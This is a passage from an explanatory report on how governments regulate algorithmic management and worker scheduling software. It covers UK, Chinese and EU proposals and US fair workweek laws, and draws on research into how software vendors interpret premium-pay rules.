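The UK government is still deciding what to require, and its *Workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from July to September. According to the law firm Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring*, the government has committed to making surveillance technology subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or employee representatives.

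China regulates platform algorithms more directly. Since 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required that platforms dispatching workers protect those workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and working time. A further draft on platform workers followed in October 2026.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could extend protection to ordinary employees. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five subjects. The aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The consultation closed on 28 September.

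The European Commission had not adopted the Quality Jobs Act by 7 December. That day, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that unions wanted the Commission to rework the act and that publication was due on 15 December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

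Publication would only begin the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, new rights for ordinary employees would take effect at the end of 2031.

Employers' groups question whether workers need new rights. BusinessEurope (2026), the main EU employers' federation, lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work and proposes a tool that gathers their requirements in one place. Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, also considers the existing safeguards sufficient. A counter-opinion at the EESC (2025), a body of employers, unions and other groups that advises the EU, cited 116 legislative instruments as evidence that there was no legal gap.

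The picker in the example could be covered by all of these laws and still have no right to contest the target, so the number of laws does not settle the matter. BusinessEurope also weakens its own case when it warns against disrupting algorithmic management that is already "firmly embedded" in companies' workflows and extends beyond AI, because the AI Act does not cover tools that don't use AI.

Employers have a stronger argument about cost and design. BusinessEurope calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and says it was made for a very specific type of company. A delivery platform's software assigns almost all of its work, whereas a small shop may use a program only to draft a weekly rota. Requiring a full impact assessment from both would burden the shop far more in proportion to its size. BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, warns that regulation could jeopardise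 up to €330 billion that generative AI might add to GDP. That estimate is less relevant, since limiting how employers time pickers' scans would not stop anyone from using generative AI.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding legislation. In July 2026 industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, published ETUC's warning that the non-legislative options under consideration would not bring the change workers need. Beyond notice and review, Aloisi and De Stefano want a ban on monitoring union activity, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and a rule that employers stay responsible for software they buy. That rule matters most when a floor manager cannot explain a score because a vendor wrote the formula.

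Both sides can cite public opinion. BusinessEurope and the European Parliament both cite a finding that 62% of Europeans view robots and AI at work positively. Parliament adds that more than 80% support rules to protect workers' privacy and 77% support involving workers in designing the technology.

### Predictable hours

US lawmakers have given some shift workers a right to predictable hours. Between 2015 and 2023, several cities and one state, Oregon, passed "fair workweek" laws, mostly for large employers in retail and food service. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, describe their common features:

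- Employers give each worker an honest estimate of the hours to expect.
- They post schedules in advance, usually two weeks ahead.
- They pay a premium to workers whose schedules they change after that.
- They offer extra shifts to existing staff before hiring anyone new.
- They leave at least 9 to 11 hours between shifts on consecutive days.

The premium makes employers pay for late changes, which earlier posting alone did not do. In Los Angeles, where the law took effect in 2023, a retailer that cuts hours late owes half the wages for the lost time. If business is slow and a manager sends a worker who earns $20 an hour home four hours early, the shop saves $80 in wages and pays a $40 premium. The worker loses $40 instead of $80, but the shop still saves $40. Head office could program its scheduling software to change a posted shift only when the saving exceeded the premium.

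Reliable schedules could also reduce input distortion, because a worker who can refuse late changes has less reason to falsely report being unavailable on Saturday night. According to Lynn and colleagues, research has found mixed results on whether the laws have made schedules more stable or improved workers' wellbeing. This may be partly because the effect depends on how employers' software applies the rules.

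### Who turns the rule into software

Lynn and colleagues interviewed 38 people between November 2022 and August 2023: eight city regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers. They also read the websites of 38 scheduling products. Of these, 32 advertised features for complying with labour law and 23 mentioned specific fair workweek rules, but none disclosed how the features worked.

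City officials write the rules and guidance, but software companies often decide what they mean in practice. The guidance resolves only simple cases. One lawyer wondered whether an employer owed a premium when a worker asked to leave early but was paid for the whole shift, since the software would record the change as the employer's. Developers settled such questions themselves or asked the employer's legal and business teams. One regulator found vendors relying on payroll accountants in other states.

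Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Regulators feared that a precise guide would show companies how to get around the law, and some gave advice only by phone or email. The fear is reasonable, but vague guidance leaves the difficult decisions to software vendors, whose customers are employers. Vendors also have little reason to write special code for a small city. One regulator said nobody would build a custom version just for Hoboken, New Jersey.

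The design of a single screen can determine whether workers get the premium. One regulator helped a vendor build a feature for workers who were owed extra pay for staying more than 15 minutes late. The developers made giving up the money the default, so workers had to decline that option before the next screen offered the payment. The feature included every choice the law required, but anyone in a hurry would lose money, and the regulator called the design cheating.

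Employers need not pay the premium for a schedule change that the worker requested, and regulators had seen managers record whichever reason avoided the payment. Even well-meaning managers could overlook the rules. One manager's software marked shifts that were too close together with a small, easily missed triangle, and she wished it would block them instead. Another system let workers take shifts that broke the city's rest rule.

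The study covers only scheduling in the United States, and the researchers did not interview any software developers. The accounts of vendors' mistakes come from regulators, who mostly see cases that went wrong, and from lawyers, two of whom also represent vendors. The interviews therefore show how software can distort a law but not how often it does. Regulators and advocates also described benefits of the software, saying that electronic records could expose managers who edited time records and disprove employers' claims that compliance was impossible.

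### What a worker can check

A worker can compare the posted schedule with the hours worked and the pay slip, but may not see why a premium is missing. Suppose a cashier stays 40 minutes late because the manager asks, and the manager records it as the cashier's own request. The pay slip shows 40 minutes' wages and no premium, as it would if the cashier had asked to stay. To spot the error, the cashier needs to see the recorded reason.

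Regulators have much more data but face similar problems. Schedules and time records often did not match, and workers' names varied between systems. Seattle's law requires a one-to-one conversation before a worker gives up the premium, but the software might record only a ticked box, so regulators had to look for text messages or ask the workers. They also struggled with the estimates of expected hours because the law did not specify how far actual schedules could differ from them.

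Lynn and colleagues recommend letting workers review their own records, add their own account of what happened and report problems to regulators anonymously. The cashier could then write that the manager had asked for the extra 40 minutes. The software would keep both accounts, and a regulator could look for managers whose staff often disagreed with the recorded reason.

Regulators could also test the software before employers use it. They could give each vendor a set of invented shifts, such as one in which a worker leaves 20 minutes late without having agreed to it, and compare the premiums the software calculates with the correct ones. They could publish some of the cases to show developers what the law requires and keep others secret so that developers couldn't write code that only passed the test. This would catch a wrong formula, but regulators would also need to watch workers use the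 software to catch a screen that steers them into giving up the premium.
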